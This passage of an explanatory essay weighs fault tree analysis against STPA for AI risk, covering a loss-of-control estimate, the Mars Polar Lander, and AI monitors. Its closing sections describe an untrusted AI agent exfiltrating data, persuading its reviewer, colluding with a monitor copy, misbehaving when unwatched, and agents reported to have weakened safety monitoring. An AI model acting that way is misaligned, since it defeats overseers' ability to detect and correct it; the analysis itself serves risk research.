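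A rough calculation from the preprint's ranges suggests that using one draw for each repeated barrier would make the interval about a fifth wider. If the six base rates also rose and fell together, the interval would be about twice as wide as with fully independent draws. The preprint's own sensitivity analysis also suggests a wider interval. Setting all the base rates to their lowest values gives 8.2%, and setting them all to their highest gives 17.9%. These are extremes rather than the ends of a 90% interval, but they come from changing only the base rates.

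Dependence between barriers could also change the estimate. The model multiplies the failure rates on each line, which assumes that getting past a hardware failsafe makes an AI no more likely to get past the kill switches. If the barriers on each line failed together as often as their individual rates allow, the same inputs would give about 38%. The preprint acknowledges that correlated failures could make its estimate too low.

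The inputs are weak. The containment figure rests partly on experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to persuade another person, playing its guard, to let it out. According to the notes in the input table, the range of 50% to 70% is inferred from such sources, not directly quoted. Many of the other entries have similar notes.

The right side of the bow tie has a separate problem. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 out of 10 if people lose control, and takes this as a sign that protective barriers would usually limit the damage. But its formula already multiplies severity by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the same inputs give a total of about 14, above the scale's maximum of 10, because the formula adds six outcomes that can happen together. The low score is therefore very weak evidence of how bad a loss of control would be.

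### Trees for products that contain a model

Carnegie Mellon University teaches fault trees for a much more modest purpose, which is to design a safe product around a model that will sometimes be wrong. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of its online textbook, uses the example of a driverless train that traps a passenger in a door:

```
Door traps a passenger                         OR
├── Both safety systems fail                   AND
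│   ├── Vision system misses the passenger     OR
│   │   ├── Model makes a wrong prediction
│   │   ├── Camera fails
│   │   └── Lighting is poor
│   └── Pressure sensor doesn't stop the door  OR
│       ├── Sensor malfunctions
│       └── Its software crashes
└── Operator overrides the safety systems
```

The tree has seven minimal cut sets, leaving aside the passenger's presence, which every cut set needs. Six are pairs, and the seventh is the operator's override alone. The chapter suggests two improvements. A second pressure sensor would turn three of the pairs into sets of three, since both sensors would have to malfunction. Keeping the door open whenever the software crashes would remove the other three pairs. Neither change would address the override, so an engineer looking at the new tree would know to work on that next.

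The chapter recommends treating the model's mistake as a basic event, because engineers can rarely say exactly why a model got something wrong. It also warns against treating mistakes as random. A model might be right 99.99% of the time and still miss every passenger who uses a wheelchair, so for those passengers the probability of a mistake is 1.

Kang takes a similar approach in *Risk and Planning for Mistakes II*, a set of lecture slides from the same university. Students draw a tree for a car that fails to stay in its lane, find the minimal cut sets and redesign the system to remove some of them. Kang explains how to calculate the top event's probability but doesn't ask students to do it. Kang also asks them why the calculation is especially hard for software. One reason is that programs tend to share faults even when different teams write them.

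This is probably the most convincing use of fault trees for AI. The top event is specific, the engineers know what the parts are, and a pressure sensor can work even when the vision model fails. The engineers can improve the design without knowing how often the model is wrong. The textbook also recommends working forwards from each part's possible failures to find accidents missing from the tree.

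*Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, an entry in a catalogue of responsible AI practices from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, recommends that project managers use the method to trace "ethical failures" in AI systems. It lists familiar drawbacks, such as the difficulty of representing time. The three known uses it lists all come from the military or aviation, so they show that the method is well established in engineering but not that it works for AI.

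### Developers and regulators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, but a company can do this without a fault tree. Touzet and colleagues found that published risk estimates, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly measure what models can do. In a fault tree, such a measurement could help estimate the probability of one basic event, for example that a model can write a convincing phishing email. It wouldn't show whether a criminal would use the model or whether the victim's defences would work.

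Touzet and colleagues suggest a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Then an interval that is too narrow could decide whether a company may release its AI. If a regulator had set a far too lenient limit of 15% for loss of control, the preprint's 90% interval would fall entirely below it, but the preprint's own result with high base rates would not.

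## What the dispute turns on, and the evidence on each point

Fault trees will miss much of what could go wrong with AI if they can't represent accidents in which every part works as intended. Hendrycks's main example of such an accident is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. But engineers had drawn a fault tree for this landing, and it included the probable cause of the crash.

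### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the engines probably shut down too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators couldn't be certain, but they had little doubt. JPL describes the likely sequence:

1. About 1,500 metres up, the lander unfolded its three legs. Each leg had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the jolt of unfolding set off at least one of them for a few hundredths of a second.
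2. The software read each sensor 100 times a second. After two signals in a row from the same leg, it recorded a touchdown.
3. At 40 metres, the software became free to stop the engines. It first checked whether any sensor was still signalling, so that it could ignore a faulty one. None was, so they all passed. But the software never erased the touchdown it had already recorded.
4. It stopped the engines, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

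The sensors behaved as engineers knew they would, and the engines responded correctly to a command. It is harder to say whether the software failed. The requirements for the whole spacecraft prohibited using the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but the software specification left this out. The software did not violate its specification, although JPL still calls what it did a software error.

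A fault tree can represent the accident either way. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish faults from failures. If a drawbridge opens because its attendant gives the command at the wrong time, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is a fault. Engineers call this a command fault, meaning that a part works properly but at the wrong time, in response to a command. Under the handbook's method, analysts look for command faults whenever they trace the causes of a component fault. Under its "No Miracles" rule, they assume that a working part will pass a problem on, rather than fail in a way that happens to stop it.

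The lander's tree might look like this:

```
Engines stop above the surface                OR
├── Engines fail
└── Software stops them too early             AND
    ├── Unfolding a leg sets off its sensor
    ├── Software records a touchdown
    └── Software doesn't erase the record
```

The usual defence of fault trees is that they can include an accident like this as long as somebody thinks of it. According to JPL, its fault tree for the landing did include a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. More than 50 senior experts drew the tree for JPL after NASA lost the lander's sister spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999. But Lockheed Martin's description of how it had designed and tested the software left them with no concerns.

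A better test might have caught the error. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of a mistake in a drawing. The engineers corrected the wiring and did not unfold the legs again. An analyst using STPA would have asked the right question, which is why the software might register a landing that hadn't happened, but could have received the same reassuring answer.

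After the crash, another fault tree led investigators to a different software error that reviews and tests had both missed. The error could have prevented the lander from switching to its backup receiver. JPL suggested that future projects consider drawing a fault tree before planning their tests, to work out which software paths to check. The investigation of Hendrycks's own example therefore supported using fault trees more, and earlier.

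### Order and feedback

Ordinary fault trees also ignore the order of events. Suppose the chatbot company has a backup filter and a switch that turns it on if the main filter crashes. If the switch breaks before the main filter crashes, the backup never starts, but if it breaks once the backup is running, filtering continues. An AND gate joining the two failures gives the same result in both cases.

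Dynamic fault trees, which Stamatelatos and colleagues added to the NASA handbook, can tell them apart. Analysts can convert such a tree into a Markov model, which lists the states the system can be in and how likely it is to move between them. This takes more work, because even ten parts that each either work or fail have 1,024 possible states. But it would help with problems like Barrett and Baum's race between safety measures and superintelligence.

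A fault tree would help much less with Hendrycks's example of adverts, where clicks and rankings keep changing each other. An analyst could add an event called "ranking becomes badly distorted", but the tree wouldn't show how the distortion grows. A simulation, or a diagram that allows loops, would show this better.

### Does STPA find more problems?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA directly with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst asks how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The participants were 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, in three groups of seven. They analysed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system,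 with two hours of training and two hours of work each time.

Their task was to list safety requirements for the software. These are the average results:

| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced almost twice as many requirements as fault trees and took about a third longer. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measure efficiency by time alone, so they conclude that fault trees were more efficient, but STPA produced about 45% more requirements per minute. The students' ratings of how easy the methods were to use did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against Koessler and Schuett's worry that STPA takes a lot of time to learn, though two hours of training on a train door is very different from analysing an AI company.

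The results are less solid than they look, partly because each group handed in one joint list, so there were only three lists per method. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted a requirement again if a second method also produced it. If so, the figures show that STPA produced longer lists, but not how many of those requirements fault trees had missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also sorted the requirements into types partly using Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA, her method.

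The task may also have favoured STPA, because it involved writing software requirements rather than working out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. The experiment didn't score cut sets or probabilities, so it supports using STPA to search for problems but provides little evidence about which method is better for analysing them afterwards.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a 2014 case study in which Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes. The analysis found hazards that the standard aviation process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. That process includes fault trees and several other methods, so the study can't show which method was responsible for the omissions. Leveson was also again assessing a method she had invented.

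None of this research involved advanced AI. Mylius, who worked on STPA during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has applied the method to an advanced AI system, but only on paper. He started from a published sketch of how a company might safely use an AI agent it doesn't trust. In the sketch, the agent does research inside the company, other AI models check its work, and a person reviews anything suspicious. Mylius looked at how the agent might send confidential data outside the company.

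He found several kinds of cause. One was an ordinary software bug, and another was that the agent might persuade the person reviewing the work. In a third scenario, the security team notices an attempted theft but delays shutting the agent down, because the company is rushing to finish its research and the team lacks the authority to insist. Competitive pressure is one of Hendrycks's diffuse causes, and here the STPA analysis linked it to a specific decision that the security team might make too late.

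Mylius says other systematic methods might produce similar results, and he didn't try any. The sketch he started from was not meant to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that he found gaps in it.

He suggests that an AI company have one or two people analyse a single threat with STPA, then compare the cost and results with those of its current methods. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents. If a second team drew a fault tree for the same threat, the trial would test the claim, made by Hendrycks and by Koessler and Schuett, that STPA suits AI better than fault tree analysis does.

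### Using probabilities without much data

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that, early in the Apollo programme, the estimated chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back safely was unacceptably low, and that this discouraged NASA from calculating such risks until after the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on FMEA and other methods that didn't need probabilities.

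The Apollo estimate may well have been too pessimistic, since all nine crews that flew to the Moon came back alive. But without a shared calculation, people at NASA could still hold very different beliefs about risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A fault tree would have shown the engineers and managers which events they disagreed about, even if it might not have produced the right number.

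The nuclear industry had the opposite problem, a number that people trusted too much. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, in which a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk from nuclear power plants. The study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the basic method was sound but the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

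Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators misunderstood what was happening, which led to an accident. Regulators had worried mostly about a large pipe breaking, but the study had found that small leaks and human error mattered more than they assumed. So its ranking of the risks was useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. After the accident, the industry began to use the method much more.

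This is a good argument for trying to estimate probabilities, but it applies less well to AI. Rasmussen's team had failure records for pumps and valves, and nobody has records like that for an AI's goals. Software also doesn't wear out at random. In each of two later tests on a similar Mars lander, unfolding the legs triggered at least one sensor for long enough to stop the engines. An early shutdown was therefore likely on any landing with that software, but an expert who trusted Lockheed Martin's description would have put the chance near zero, an estimate that would have reflected the expert's knowledge more than the lander's actual risk.

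Companies can collect data on some barriers. In the system that Mylius analysed, regular simulated attacks test the monitors and the human reviewer. The share of attacks they miss could serve as their failure probability in a fault tree, although real attacks may be harder to spot. No similar test would show whether a future superintelligence would have safe goals.

Mylius thinks expert judgement without numbers may be the best approach where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe. Koessler and Schuett also gave priority to methods that don't need numbers, but they say companies should at least try to estimate probabilities, because doing so makes concerns more concrete and easier to compare. The nuclear record supports Koessler and Schuett, as long as companies use the estimates to decide what to work on and don't treat the total as a measurement.

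### When one AI guards another

Koessler and Schuett wrote that companies should reconsider the hardware techniques if, for example, safeguards come to depend on hardware, AI systems start to keep other dangerous AI systems in check, or AI becomes part of critical infrastructure.

Companies already use AI models to screen what people ask their chatbots and what the chatbots answer, and to watch for misbehaviour by agents. An AI monitor has a similar role to a hardware safety valve, in that the company needs to know how often it will fail and what else would have to fail at the same time. Fault trees are best suited to answering these questions. In Mylius's scenario, a theft that the monitors could have stopped happens only if the agent attempts it, the monitors miss it, and the human reviewer either doesn't see it or approves it.

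Koessler and Schuett also excluded techniques for making people more reliable at routine tasks, because they couldn't find any routine task at an AI company where a mistake could lead to catastrophe. They said this might change if employees had to oversee a dangerous AI. Reviewing an untrusted agent's work every day would be such a task. The NASA handbook explains how to include human errors in a fault tree.

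However, an agent that can act on the barriers meant to contain it breaks the assumption that they fail independently. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Unlike a valve, an agent might also wait until nobody is watching before it misbehaves. In Mylius's scenario, one of the monitors is another copy of the agent, so the two might cooperate. An analyst can add these possibilities to the tree as common causes, but failure rates from ordinary tests won't show how likely they are.

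These changes also don't address Koessler and Schuett's other objections, about yes-or-no events, linear chains and overlap with bow ties. Koessler and Schuett advised reconsidering the excluded techniques but did not recommend them.

For critical infrastructure, the answer depends on what the AI does. A chatbot that helps a power company write emails changes very little, but if an AI controls the cooling pumps at a nuclear plant, the plant's engineers will have to add it to the fault trees they already use for the pumps.
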